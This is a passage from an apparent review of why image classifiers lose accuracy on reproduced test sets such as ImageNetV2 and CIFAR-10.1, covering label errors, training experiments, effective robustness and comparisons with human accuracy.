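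The two keys also differ because ReaL, the key for the original images, relies on suggestions from models available by 2020, while the ImageNetV2 key relies on suggestions from a much newer model. Vasudevan and colleagues' review found that newer models give valid answers that older models never proposed. The newest of the 315 models may therefore miss credit for more valid answers on the original images than on ImageNetV2, which would make their drop look smaller.

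A difference in how many images were left out may have had the opposite effect. ReaL discarded 6.3% of the original images because they had no label left after relabelling, while the ImageNetV2 key lacks a label for only 1.3% of its images. If the discarded images were unusually difficult, leaving them out raised scores on the original set and widened the drop.

### What the ASMA results mean

ASMA doesn't measure the drop on ordinary images very well, because it groups images by their number of labels and gives each group the same weight. In the original set, the 39,394 images with one label count as much as the 161 with five. Models could lose a lot of accuracy on single-label images with little effect on their ASMA.

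The published formula also has a problem, because it checks all 1,000 classes for each image and gives credit for every class that the model correctly leaves out. If an image had three labels and a model predicted three wrong ones, the model would disagree with the key on only six classes and score 99.4%. But the paper reports scores of around 70% for its best models on a set of composite images, so those scores must come from a different calculation.

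The paper's own results also don't fit its conclusion that models do equally well or better on ImageNetV2. When it compares images with the same number of labels, the models' median subgroup accuracy is still lower on ImageNetV2 in most cases. The paper acknowledges this remaining difference when it reports these results.

The composite images are a separate test called PatchML. Each contains two to nine objects cut out of original ImageNet images and placed on a black background. Models trained with one label per image often ranked several of the objects near the top, which shows that these models can recognise more than one object at a time. But PatchML has no old and new versions to compare, so it can't show why accuracy drops on ImageNetV2.

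### Model confidence

Anzaku and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which they compared accuracy on subsets of the images, chosen partly by how uncertain the models were. They found a smaller drop on ImageNetV2 than the first reports suggested.

This could happen even if the full drop were real. Suppose a model is confident on 80% of the original images and 70% of the new ones. In both sets, it is right 95% of the time when confident and 50% of the time otherwise. Its overall accuracy falls from 86% to 81.5%, even though its accuracy on the confident and uncertain subsets is unchanged. The subsets would show that the model is less confident on images it is more likely to get wrong, but not that people find those images hard too or that the labels are at fault.

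### Wrong labels among the images that every model misses

Wrong official labels also affect top-1 accuracy. Guo reports that 11.9% of ImageNetV2's official labels are wrong according to Anzaku and colleagues' labels. For the original images, the figure is 15.7% according to ReaL and 11.1% according to Volkov and colleagues' labels. Wrong labels therefore don't seem to be much more common in ImageNetV2, although this comparison is also uncertain because the figures rely on different sets of corrected labels.

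But wrong labels seem to cost models more on ImageNetV2. Guo tested 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet labels and counted the images that all of them missed. Combining the counts with the shares of wrong labels gives the following percentages of each test set:

| Images that all 66 models miss | Original (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.8 | 7.3 |
| Official label wrong | 2.3 to 2.6 | 4.8 |
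| Official label right | 1.2 to 1.5 | 2.4 |

All 66 models lose about 3.5 points of accuracy because ImageNetV2 has a larger share of images that none of them gets right. Wrong labels account for 2.2 to 2.5 of those points, depending on which of the two relabellings of the original images is used.

The models all miss about 40% of the wrongly labelled images in ImageNetV2, but only about 20% of those in the original test set. They may have learned some of the original labelling mistakes from the training images, which would be an extreme form of the tendency that Beyer and colleagues found. A model that repeats such a mistake is marked correct on the original test set but could be marked wrong on ImageNetV2.

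Anzaku and colleagues' procedure may have made this effect look larger. The annotators saw EVA-02's best guesses first, so on a difficult image they may have accepted its mistake and rejected a correct official label. Guo also used two vision-language models, which can answer questions about images, to check the official labels. After correction for these two models' known error rates, the estimated share of wrong labels among the ImageNetV2 images that every model missed was 53%, compared with 67% by the human key. At 53%, wrong labels would account for about 1.5 points of the drop.

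Volkov and colleagues estimate the number of wrong labels in ImageNetV2 using images on which two recent models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g, gave the same answer. That answer conflicted with the official label on 11.2% of these images in ImageNetV2, and with the corrected labels on 4.7% in the original set. They treat the excess as evidence of at least 436 wrong labels in ImageNetV2. The estimate assumes that the models make real errors equally often on both sets, so it can't be used to explain why models do worse on ImageNetV2.

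### Why the two corrections cannot be added

Under top-1 scoring, models lose about 11 points on ImageNetV2. The human trial scored people and models with the same consistently built answer key, and the models lost 5 to 8 points. Labels therefore account for roughly 3 to 6 points of the drop. The number of images with several labels could explain only part of this, but wrong labels and learned labelling habits could plausibly explain much of the rest.

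Engstrom and colleagues' correction for biased matching removes 8.1 points of an 11.7-point drop and leaves 3.6. Also subtracting the 3 to 6 points due to labels would remove 11 to 14 points in total, so models could score higher on ImageNetV2 than on the original images. But adding the two corrections counts some images twice, because the official labels that crowd workers hesitate to tick are often the ones that cause a model's valid answer to be marked wrong.

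Suppose cluttered images make up 20% of the original set and 30% of the new one, with these invented results:

| | Clear images (%) | Cluttered images (%) | Original set (%) | New set (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who tick the label | 95 | 55 | 87 | 83 | 4 |
| Top-1 accuracy | 85 | 45 | 77 | 73 | 4 |
| Multi-label accuracy | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 | 0 |

Multi-label scoring removes the whole 4-point drop. Reweighting the new images to match the original selection frequencies also removes it, because this restores the original share of cluttered images. Both corrections account for the same 4 points, so adding their effects would count the drop twice.

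The matching correction and multi-label scoring probably overlap only partly. A worker shown a photograph of a hammer and a screwdriver may readily tick "hammer" even though a model answers "screwdriver", so some label effects don't change selection frequency. An unusual view of a single object may get few ticks even though its label is correct and complete. The drop remaining after both corrections would be 3.6 points if the matching correction already covers everything that multi-label scoring removes, and zero if the two don't overlap.

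Applying the matching correction to multi-label accuracy would measure the overlap directly. ImageNetV2 already has the 40-worker selection frequencies and the new labels, but nobody seems to have published this analysis. The analysis would also need equally thorough labels for the original images, such as those of Volkov and colleagues.

The comparison with people requires only the correction for labels, because people and models classified the same images.

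## Training experiments on whether the new images are harder or only different

Training experiments change the model, whereas the corrections for matching and labels change how researchers weight or score the images. If a model loses accuracy on the new images only because they differ from the ones it learned from, training it on images like the new ones should restore its accuracy. If the new images are harder for that kind of model, it should still do worse on them after that training.

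### What each explanation predicts

A complete experiment would train one model on old images and another on the same number of new ones, then test both on unseen images from each collection. These invented results show what to expect:

| Explanation | Trained on old, tested on old (%) | Trained on old, tested on new (%) | Trained on new, tested on new (%) | Trained on new, tested on old (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
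| Only different | 93 | 85 | 93 | 85 |
| Only harder | 93 | 85 | 85 | 93 |
| Some of each | 93 | 85 | 88 | 90 |

In the last row, training on new images recovers 3 of the 8 points that the first model lost, and the other 5 remain.

None of these outcomes shows how accurately people would classify the new images. A network might need thousands of examples to recognise frogs photographed from below, while a person recognises them at first sight. Such images would be harder only for the network. Conversely, a network trained on blurred photographs might learn to classify them well while people still struggle, so the images would count as merely different even though people find them harder.

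### Adding CIFAR-10.1 images to the training data

Recht and colleagues tried a small version of this experiment in 2018. They added a random sample of 1,010 CIFAR-10.1 images, balanced across the ten classes, to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They retrained a VGG-16, a convolutional network, on the combined set and tested it on the remaining 1,011 CIFAR-10.1 images. Its accuracy was 85.1% and 85.4% on two random splits, compared with 84.9% without the extra training images.

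The same network scores 93.6% on the original test set. With 1,011 test images, the margin of error is about 2.2 points, so the experiment rules out a full or nearly full recovery but could easily miss a gain of 1 or 2 points.

The 2018 report takes the result as evidence that there is no large distribution shift between the two sets. The 2019 paper adds the possibility that the network cannot learn the new distribution. A third possibility is that 1,010 images, only 2% of the enlarged training set, are too few to matter.

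A simple model from the 2018 report helps to show how little those images might change. Suppose both test sets contain the same two kinds of image, easy and hard, and every classifier makes κ times as many errors on the hard ones. If hard images make up a share p of the original set and q of the new one, then

new error rate / original error rate = (1 + (κ − 1)q) / (1 + (κ − 1)p).

This ratio is the same for every classifier, so the scores fall on a straight line. With κ = 10, p = 5% and q = 15%, the ratio is 2.35/1.45 ≈ 1.62, and the line is

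new accuracy = 1.62 × original accuracy − 62,

with accuracies in per cent. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted in 2018 has the same slope and an intercept of −65.5, give or take 3.2. They offer the model only as an illustration, and other values of κ, p and q would fit as well.

If these values were right, the original training set would already contain about 2,500 hard images. The 1,010 new images would add about 150 more and raise the hard share from 5.0% to 5.2%. Retraining would then have almost no effect, whether or not a network could learn to classify hard images given more of them. However, the network would still get many of the hard test images wrong after training on 2,500 hard images, which fits "harder" better than "different".

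### Training a network to tell the sets apart

If the new images looked systematically different from the originals, a network might learn to tell which set an image came from. Recht and colleagues trained two ResNets to do this on 1,600 images from each set, then tested them on another 400 from each. Random guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Network | Trained from scratch (%) | First trained on CIFAR-10 classes (%) |
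|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 | 50.1 | 52.9 |
| ResNet-110 | 50.3 | 53.1 |

All four 95% intervals include 50%, so the sets are unlikely to differ in an obvious way, such as a change in sharpness or colour across most of the new images.

But a shift large enough to cause the accuracy drop can be hard to detect. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) cite a standard bound under which a model's accuracy on two distributions can differ by at most the distance d between them. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of labelled images. With this distance, the best possible detector, shown equal numbers of images from each distribution, would be right (1 + d)/2 of the time.

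ResNet-110 loses 8.3 points on CIFAR-10.1, so d must be at least 0.083, and a perfect detector could reach at least 54.2% accuracy. The weakest classifier in the 2019 paper loses 15.4 points, which raises that minimum to 57.7%. The best trained detector reached 53.1%, with an interval of 49.6 to 56.6%. The trained detectors probably failed to detect a real difference, which isn't surprising because they had only 3,200 training images. They also had no class labels, so they could not have detected whether one set had more wrong labels than the other.

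### Tuning and cross-validation

Some training settings might suit the original test images too closely. Recht and colleagues trained the VGG-16 with every combination of seven learning rates, five strengths of dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and five strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights). The best of these 175 combinations raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 only from 85.3% to 85.8%. Even this gain is probably a little too high, because the best of so many combinations tends to score well partly by luck.

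The search covered one network and three settings. Miller and colleagues later varied model size, regularisation and the training algorithm for many kinds of classifier, with CIFAR-10.2, a second reproduced version of CIFAR-10, as the new test set. They also stopped training at different points and trained on random subsets containing 1% to 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images. All of these changes moved a model's accuracy on the two test sets along the same trend line. More training on the original images therefore improves accuracy on the new ones, but by no more than the gain on the original test set would predict.

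Training a model to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading pixel changes didn't help either. Recht and colleagues tested one such model, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10.1 was almost exactly what the trend for ordinary models predicts.

Cross-validation checks whether the original division into training and test images happened to produce an easy test set. Recht and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10 as they had on ImageNet, setting aside a fifth of the training images at a time.

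| Network | Original test set (%) | Five parts, each set aside in turn (%) | CIFAR-10.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-15 | 93.6 | 93.5 to 94.0 | 84.9 |
| Wide ResNet | 95.7 | 96.0 to 96.5 | 89.7 |
| Shake-Shake with Cutout | 97.1 | 97.2 to 97.4 | 93.0 |

The original test set was therefore no easier than other samples from the same collection. But the same students selected the images in all five parts in the same way, so cross-validation cannot detect anything that makes the whole collection easier than CIFAR-10.1.

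Near-duplicates in that collection raise a typical original score by only about 0.6 points. Recht and colleagues counted two images as near-duplicates if they showed the same object in the same pose, allowing for changes in zoom, colour, stretch or position. They did not count a photograph of the same object from another angle. The 0.6-point estimate leaves out looser similarities like this, which could also help models on the original test images.

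### CIFAR-10.2

CIFAR-10.2 was large enough for the training experiment, but CIFAR-10.1 was too small. Lu, Nott and colleagues prepared CIFAR-10.2 for their paper *Harder or Different? A Closer Look at Distribution Shift in Dataset Reproduction* (2020). Its public repository, *CIFAR 10.2*, provides 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images. Ludwig Schmidt, one of the paper's seven authors, had helped build CIFAR-10.1, and the other six were new to the project.

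With a separate training set, researchers can train a model on new images and compare it with one trained on old images. Write A(old→new) for the accuracy of a model trained on old images and tested on new ones, and likewise for the other pairs. The drop then splits into two parts:

A(old→old) − A(old→new) = [A(old→old) − A(new→new)] + [A(new→new) − A(old→new)].

The first bracketed term is the hardness gap, which remains even when the model has trained on images like those in the test set. The second is the difference gap, which such training removes.

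*Harder or Different?* (Müller, Evans and colleagues, 2024), a study of fake speech detection, uses this formula and summarises the CIFAR-10.2 result for comparison. It reports that Lu and colleagues found an average drop in accuracy of about 15 points, 10 because the new images were harder and 5 because they were different.

That split is also compatible with the failed retraining on CIFAR-10.1. If a third of VGG-16's 8.3-point drop came from the new images being different rather than harder, full training on similar images would recover about 2.8 points. Training on only 1,010 images would presumably recover less, and a gain that small could fall within the 2.2-point margin.

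The split is fair only if both models learn from the same number of images. CIFAR-10 has five times as many training images as CIFAR-10.2, so a model trained on all 50,000 would have an advantage, which would raise the formula's estimate of hardness. On CIFAR-10.1, a drop of 15 points is typical of models that score only about 83% on the original test set. The models compared here may therefore have been fairly weak, as they would be if they had all trained on about 10,000 images.

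### Hardness depends on the model

The speech study helps check what the formula measures. Müller and colleagues cut recordings from eight seconds to a quarter of a second, which removes information, and applied the formula to four detectors. They measured the equal error rate, the error rate when a detector is set to miss fakes at the same rate as it rejects genuine speech.

For the detector RawNet2, the error rate rose by 33.4 points, of which 30.4 were due to hardness. For WhisperDF, which builds on a model already trained on other speech, it rose by 25.1 points, of which only 8.4 were due to hardness. Hardness therefore accounted for about nine-tenths of the rise for RawNet2 but one-third for WhisperDF, even though the recordings and the cut were the same. The hardness gap depends on the kind of model as well as on the images or recordings, so it doesn't measure intrinsic difficulty.

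Müller and colleagues suggest that more advanced models may overcome a drop caused by harder images, but that greater capacity alone is less likely to overcome one caused by different images. If so, the 10 points for CIFAR-10.2 partly reflect the limits of the models at the time.

The hardness gap can also come from how the new set was built. If its images are more varied, 10,000 of them will cover their range less well than 10,000 original images do, so a model will make more errors even after training on them. Wrong labels in the new test set also count as hardness, because a well-trained model's correct answers to mislabelled images are marked as errors. Greater variety would not necessarily lower people's accuracy, but wrong labels would lower their measured accuracy even if they recognised every object.

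A finding that the new images are mostly harder, not just different, doesn't conflict with the trial in which nine graduate students did about equally well on the hardest images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. It is evidence against the simplest explanation of model brittleness, that models fail only because they have never seen images like the new ones. If a model still struggles after training on such images, either the model has a deeper limitation or the images have a defect that would make them hard for people too.

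### Looking for visible causes

To find out whether the new images are harder or only different, researchers need to know what is in the images that models get wrong. *Deephys* (2023) investigates this by examining which images activate individual units in a network. The network in its comparison scored about 10% lower on CIFAR-10.2 than on CIFAR-10, although the images in the two sets look much alike.

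The units responded to nearly the same features in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, with little sign of unfamiliar features in the new images. For example, one unit responded to dogs in both sets, and another to planes. When *Deephys* compared the images involved in particular confusions, such as between planes and dogs, it found many more mislabelled and difficult ones in CIFAR-10.2.

This fits a drop caused mostly by harder images, but the comparison with people depends on whether those images are mislabelled or difficult to recognise. If wrong labels cause most of the drop, correcting them would shrink it for both models and people. People might lose much less accuracy than models if the labels are right and the objects are just hard for a network to recognise. Examples of confused images don't show how much each cause contributes. They also don't settle the question for CIFAR-10.1, where Recht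 and colleagues found that even the images every model missed were valid and recognisable.

Recht and colleagues suggested that object size, unusual poses and filters might help explain the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2, but they did not test this. To test it directly, people could record these properties for images from both test sets without knowing which set each image came from. Researchers could then check whether the properties are more common in ImageNetV2 and whether models are less accurate on images that have them. If unusual poses were more common and harder for models, adding more of them to the training data would show whether models can learn to handle them.

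ImageNetV2 is too small for such training because it has only ten images per class, compared with about 1,200 in the original training set. Even the full pool of Flickr candidates has only about 208 per class, and most of those are unusable. To find out how much of the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 comes from the images being harder and how much from their being different, researchers would have to collect a much larger set of new images, using the same selection steps for training and testing. They would also need to train the comparison model on a sample of the old images as small as the new set, and that model would be far less accurate than the models in the human trial.

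## Where people stand against the trend across models

More accurate models tend to lose less accuracy on the reproduced test sets, and trained people are more accurate than most models. People might therefore lose little on ImageNetV2 only because they are good at the task, and an equally accurate model might lose just as little. The trend across models provides a check, because it predicts how much accuracy such a model would lose.

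### A model of skill and difficulty

The straight lines that Recht and colleagues fitted to old and new ImageNet accuracies become more exact after a probit transform. This replaces an accuracy α with Φ⁻¹(α), the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, as in the comparison of crowd workers with models. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The transform stretches the scale near 100%, so going from 98 to 99% is a step of 0.27, while going from 50 to 51% is a step of only 0.03. For 66 ImageNet models, the largest distance from the line falls from 4.4 points to 1.0 after the transform, according to Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*

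Recht and colleagues' simple model of skill and difficulty, also used for that comparison, shows how such a line could arise. It assumes that a classifier with skill *a* gets an image of difficulty *t* right with probability Φ(*a* − *t*), and that difficulties are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

Φ(a − t) is the probability that a standard normal variable Z is at most a − t, which is the same as the probability that Z + t is at most a. For a randomly chosen image, Z + t is normal with mean μ and variance σ² + 1. The classifier's accuracy on the whole set is therefore

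Φ((a − μ)/√(σ² + 1)),

and the probit of that accuracy is x = (a − μ)/√(σ² + 1).

Now let the original set have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and the new set μ₂ and σ₂. On the original set, a = μ₁ + x₁√(σ₁² + 1). Substituting this into the formula for the new set gives

x₂ = u·x₁ + v,

with u = √(σ₁² + 1)/√(σ₂² + 1) and v = (μ₁ − μ₂)/√(σ₂² + 1).

Skill no longer appears in the equation, and u and v depend only on the two test sets, so every classifier must lie on the same line. If the new images are harder on average, v is negative, and if their difficulty varies more, u is below 1.

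Recht and colleagues stress that they don't mean this as the true explanation, and they note that other S-shaped curves would give similar lines. "Difficulty" here means anything that makes classifiers miss an image, including a wrong label. Guo screened a pool of images for ones that a first group of models tended to miss, then tested 36 other models on them. These scored 72% on the whole pool but only 23% on the screened images, so different models tend to miss the same images. They scored 45% on the screened images with verified labels, so some of the apparent difficulty came from the labels.

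### What the line predicts for people

If people were just another kind of classifier on this scale of difficulty, they would lie on the models' line too. The multi-label accuracies from the human trial on ImageNetV2 make it possible to work out an example. ResNet-50 fell from 84.2 to 75.7%, or from 1.003 to 0.697 on the probit scale. FixRes fell from 95.5 to 89.6%, or from 1.695 to 1.259. The line through these two points is

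x₂ = 0.81x₁ − 0.12.

Human A's 91.9% on the original images has a probit of 1.398. The line turns this into 1.018, which corresponds to an accuracy of 84.6%. The same calculation for all five people gives:

| Person | Original images (%) | ImageNetV2, predicted (%) | ImageNetV2, actual (%) | Points above the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | 91.9 | 84.6 | 91.1 | 6.5 |
| Human B | 94.7 | 88.4 | 93.9 | 5.5 |
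| Human C | 96.2 | 90.7 | 96.7 | 6.0 |
| Human D | 95.7 | 89.9 | 94.8 | 4.9 |
| Human E | 97.3 | 92.6 | 96.5 | 3.9 |

This is only an illustration, because two models determine the whole line. The average of 5.4 points has a sampling margin of error of roughly 3 points, mostly because FixRes's accuracies are uncertain. AdvProp, the third model in the trial's main results, lies 1.5 points above the line, and using it in place of FixRes lowers the average for people to 3.8 points. However, the pattern is the same when Shankar and colleagues plot all their models. The models follow a line below the diagonal, which marks equal accuracy on both sets, while all five people are close to the diagonal.

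High accuracy alone therefore doesn't explain why people lose so little. Human A is the clearest example, having been less accurate than FixRes on the original images but more accurate on the new ones. In the skill and difficulty model, no value of a can put a person above the line, so one shared scale of difficulty can't fit both people and models. The new images must differ from the originals in some way that lowers models' accuracy but hardly affects people's. Their errors also suggest this, since people mostly struggled with dogs, while the images that every model missed mostly showed objects.

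The comparison is less clear for objects alone. People scored 97% or more on the original object images, so the models' trend line predicts only a small drop for them. Repeating the calculation with the object scores puts people only 2.6 points above the line on average, which could be due to chance. Less accurate people would provide a stronger test. The line predicts that someone who scored 84% on the original images would lose more than 8 points, which a trial of the same size could easily detect. Untrained people, whom the trial left out, would probably score in this lower range.

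### Effective robustness

The last column of the table shows what researchers call effective robustness. Rohan Taori and colleagues introduced the term in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* because neither accuracy on a new test set nor the drop in accuracy is a good measure of robustness by itself. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the new images, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5.

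Their solution is to compare each model with what its original accuracy would predict. If acc₁ and acc₂ are a model's accuracies on the original and new sets, its effective robustness is

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where β is the trend line for ordinary models. Taori and colleagues fitted β to 78 models trained on the standard ImageNet training images with no special method for robustness. They used a logit scale, which stretches accuracies in much the same way as the probit.

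A model can have high effective robustness and still be a poor classifier, so it is also useful to measure relative robustness, the change in acc₂ that a training method causes. For example, models trained to withstand tiny, deliberately misleading pixel changes had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test set of neighbouring video frames, but this training lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50 models on that set by an average of 8.5 points.

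Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and found that most methods designed to improve robustness didn't lift models above the line on natural changes of test set. The main exception was training on larger and more varied sets of images. On four new test sets, including ImageNetV2, their examples of accurate models above the line have an effective robustness of 1.1 to 2.1 points. But more data didn't always help, as a network trained on 300 million images from a Google collection was 0.23 points below the line.

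Going by the illustration above, people have an effective robustness of about 4 to 5 points on ImageNetV2. The figures for models and people aren't strictly comparable, because Taori and colleagues scored models against the single official label, while the human trial scored people against several. But no model in that trial came close to people under the same scoring.

### How closely models follow the trend

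The trend would be less informative if it held only for the similar convolutional networks that Recht and colleagues had mostly tested. Miller and colleagues therefore tested a much wider range of classifiers, including older methods such as nearest neighbours, which gives an image the label of the most similar training images. They trained more than 3,000 models in all, for several kinds of task. On the reproduced test sets, the lines fit almost perfectly on the probit scale:

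| Original set | Reproduced set | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |

R² is the share of the variation in new accuracy that the line explains, so if it were 1, every model would lie exactly on the line. A person 4 or 5 points above the line is unusual, because even very different kinds of classifier lie very close to it.

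Models' accuracies on an original and a new test set do not always fall close to a line. On tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% accuracy on the hospitals seen in training scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on a new one. When Miller and colleagues added ordinary random noise to CIFAR-10 images, the linear fit had an R² of only 0.44. The relationship can even reverse, so that models with higher original accuracy do worse on the new data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy labels in the training data, together with irrelevant features, can be enough to cause this reversal. The close fit on the reproduced sets therefore can't be assumed to hold for other test sets or models, and it needs an explanation.

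Miller and colleagues also tested networks that had first been trained on ImageNet. Training these networks further on CIFAR-10 raised their accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.2, but they stayed on the usual line. ImageNet networks can also classify CIFAR-10 images without further training if their answers are limited to the CIFAR-10 classes, which also occur in ImageNet. Networks used this way formed a second line, which was closer to the line of equal accuracy on both sets but still below it.

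This is evidence about whether the new images are harder or only different. The untouched ImageNet networks had not been trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-10.2, so training gave them no advantage on the original images. Miller and colleagues conclude that part of the usual drop in accuracy comes from training on the original images, and the rest from the new images being harder for current methods. This agrees with the split that Lu and colleagues found by training on CIFAR-10.2.

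In the same passage, they say people do about equally well on both test sets. The human trial on CIFAR-10 supports this only for the hardest images from the original set and CIFAR-10.1, and it didn't include CIFAR-10.2.

### Why models fall on a line

Mania and Sra explain the linear trend by the models' similarity. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80% on the original set, and each correctly classifies every image that the weaker ones do. The images then fall into four groups: all three models get 60% of the images right, only the two better models get another 10%, only the best gets a further 10%, and none gets the last 20%.

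The layers change size on a new test set. Suppose the first shrinks from 60% to 45% of the images, while the two 10% layers both grow to 12%. The models score 45, 57 and 69%, which lie exactly on a line. If the second layer grows to 12.5% and the third stays at 10%, they score 45, 57.5 and 67.5%, which puts the middle model only 1.25 points above the line through the other two. As long as the layers after the first change by similar proportions, the models stay close to a line.

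Real models come fairly close to this. Mania and Sra compared every pair of 66 ImageNet models. The less accurate model was right and the more accurate one wrong on less than 9% of the images for every pair, and on less than 5% for about three-quarters of the pairs. The layers also changed only moderately between ImageNet and ImageNetV2. Both conditions matter. If models with these three accuracies made their errors independently, a change of test set as large as the one between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 could put the middle model 16 points off the line.

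People's errors seem to be much less like the models' errors than the models' are like one another's. A statistical test in the human trial gives a rough idea of how much less. On ImageNetV2, Human B made about 60 errors and FixRes about 102. Shankar and colleagues compared the two with McNemar's test, whose basic form squares the difference in errors and divides it by the number of images that exactly one of the two got wrong. Their p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁴ corresponds to a result of about 13.8, so that number was around

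(102 − 60)²/13.8 ≈ 128.

FixRes and B must then have shared about (102 + 60 − 128)/2 = 17 errors. They would have shared about 6 by chance, and 60 if FixRes had missed everything that B missed. The correlation between their errors was therefore about 0.15.

Models agree with each other far more. Mania and Sra report that the share of images on which two ImageNet models are both right or both wrong is about 25 percentage points higher than it would be if their errors were independent. For two models with 75% accuracy, that is a correlation of about 0.67. Wrong official labels inflate this figure because they make models fail together, but they probably don't account for the whole difference. A classifier unlike the others can lie above the trend line even when the test set changes little, so similarity between models fits the human result as well as the trend. Mania and Sra leave open why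 models are so similar.

Miller and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on what a classifier could know about the change. In their simplified setting, there are two classes, and each image is a list of d numbers. The images of one class are scattered around a centre m, and those of the other around −m, with the same spread s in every direction. A linear classifier adds up the numbers with a set of weights w and answers according to the sign of the total. Its accuracy has the probit

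x₁ = (w·m)/(s‖w‖),

where w·m multiplies the two lists term by term and adds up the results, and ‖w‖ is the length of w.

In the new test set, the centre moves to pm + qΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the spread becomes rs. The new probit is

x₂ = (p/r)·x₁ + (q/(rs))·(w·Δ)/‖w‖.

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. The second depends on how far the classifier's weights point along Δ. If the classifier learned nothing about Δ, this term is tiny, because two independently chosen directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. With d = 100,000, as in the paper's simulation, (w·Δ)/‖w‖ is typically about 0.003. All such classifiers therefore fall almost exactly on the line.

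A classifier trained on other data may have picked up information about Δ, which can place it above the line. The same might be true of people, who have seen objects in many contexts that ImageNet's training images don't cover. This explanation of the human result is plausible, but it comes from a setting far simpler than real photographs, and nobody has tested it on people.

### CLIP and later models

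In late 2020, Mania and Sra knew of no model that matched people's robustness on CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNetV2. In early 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with captions. CLIP can classify images without training on ImageNet labels, by comparing each image with a written description of every class. In a revision of their paper, Mania and Sra called CLIP the only model with improved robustness on ImageNetV2 and guessed that its errors were unlike those of earlier models. Other models trained on very large collections had shown no significant improvement on ImageNetV2. On CIFAR-10.2, Miller and colleagues found two versions of CLIP only slightly above the usual trend line, and below the ImageNet networks that had never trained on CIFAR-10.

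Many later models also learned from huge collections of web images. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a network trained on images without labels or captions and compares it with other strong models on both ImageNet test sets. For every model except ViT-22B, the researchers kept the network fixed and trained only a simple linear classifier on top of it, using the standard ImageNet training images. These figures for SigLIP 2, Perception Encoder and the other competitors may differ from those in the competitors' own papers. The ViT-22B figures come from a 2023 paper that used a somewhat different procedure.

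The last column of the table estimates each model's effective robustness. It uses a probit line through AlexNet and PNASNet, two of the models that Recht and colleagues tested in 2019:

| Model | Original, top-1 (%) | ImageNetV2, top-1 (%) | Drop (points) | Points above the 2019 line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B | 89.5 | 83.2 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 7.5 | 1.3 |
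| Perception Encoder | 89.3 | 81.6 | 7.7 | 1.0 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 7.8 | 1.6 |
| AIMv2 | 87.9 | 79.5 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9 | 79.3 | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 77.1 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Franca | 84.8 | 75.3 | 9.5 | 0.7 |

These models lose less than PNASNet, which lost 10.7 points, but the old line would predict much of that improvement from their higher accuracy. It predicts a loss of about 9 points for a model with DINOv3's 88.4% accuracy, and DINOv3 lost 7. Differences of a few tenths of a point in the last column mean little, because the line is based on two models and is extended here beyond PNASNet's 82.9%.

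Two details of the procedure may make the drops slightly larger. *DINOv3* chose each linear classifier's settings by its accuracy on the original test set, which favours that set a little. Training a classifier on ImageNet images may also reduce a model's robustness. Miller and colleagues cite a concurrent study in which pretrained models gained accuracy but lost effective robustness during further training for a particular task. SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder might therefore lose less accuracy if they classified images using class descriptions, as CLIP does.

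The table dates from August 2025, so it doesn't cover models released in 2026.

### Why these drops cannot be set beside the human one

DINOv3's 7-point drop can't be compared directly with people's half-point drop, because the models' scores in this table are top-1 accuracies, while people got credit for any valid label. Giving the models in the human trial the same credit removed roughly 3 to 6 points of their drop. If it removed as much for DINOv3, between 1 and 4 points would remain, and the human drop could be as large as 1.8. The top-1 figures therefore can't show whether the best current models still lose more accuracy than people do.

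Results from Vasudevan and colleagues allow a more direct estimate for their large network from 2022, which scored 97.8% on the trial's original images. The network made about 900 apparent errors on ImageNetV2. If those errors come from the standard version of 10,000 images, and the expert panel would overturn 47% of them, as it did in its sample, the network's true accuracy on ImageNetV2 is about 95.2%.

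That would be a drop of 2.6 points, with a margin of about 1.3. For a model that starts at 97.8%, the line through ResNet-50 and FixRes predicts 93.5%, while a person who started there and lost half a point would score 97.3%. The network seems to fall about halfway between these two figures. The estimate is rough because it combines results from different samples of images, but it suggests that newer models may have closed part of the gap.

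Another difficulty is that models trained on billions of web images may have seen some of the test images, perhaps with captions that name the object. Both ImageNet test sets consist mostly of photographs from Flickr, and Recht and colleagues put ImageNetV2 online in 2019. A model's accuracy drop would look too large if it had seen more of the original images and too small if it had seen more of the new ones. A small drop is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for such a model than for a network trained only on ImageNet.

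### Whether anyone has repeated the human comparison

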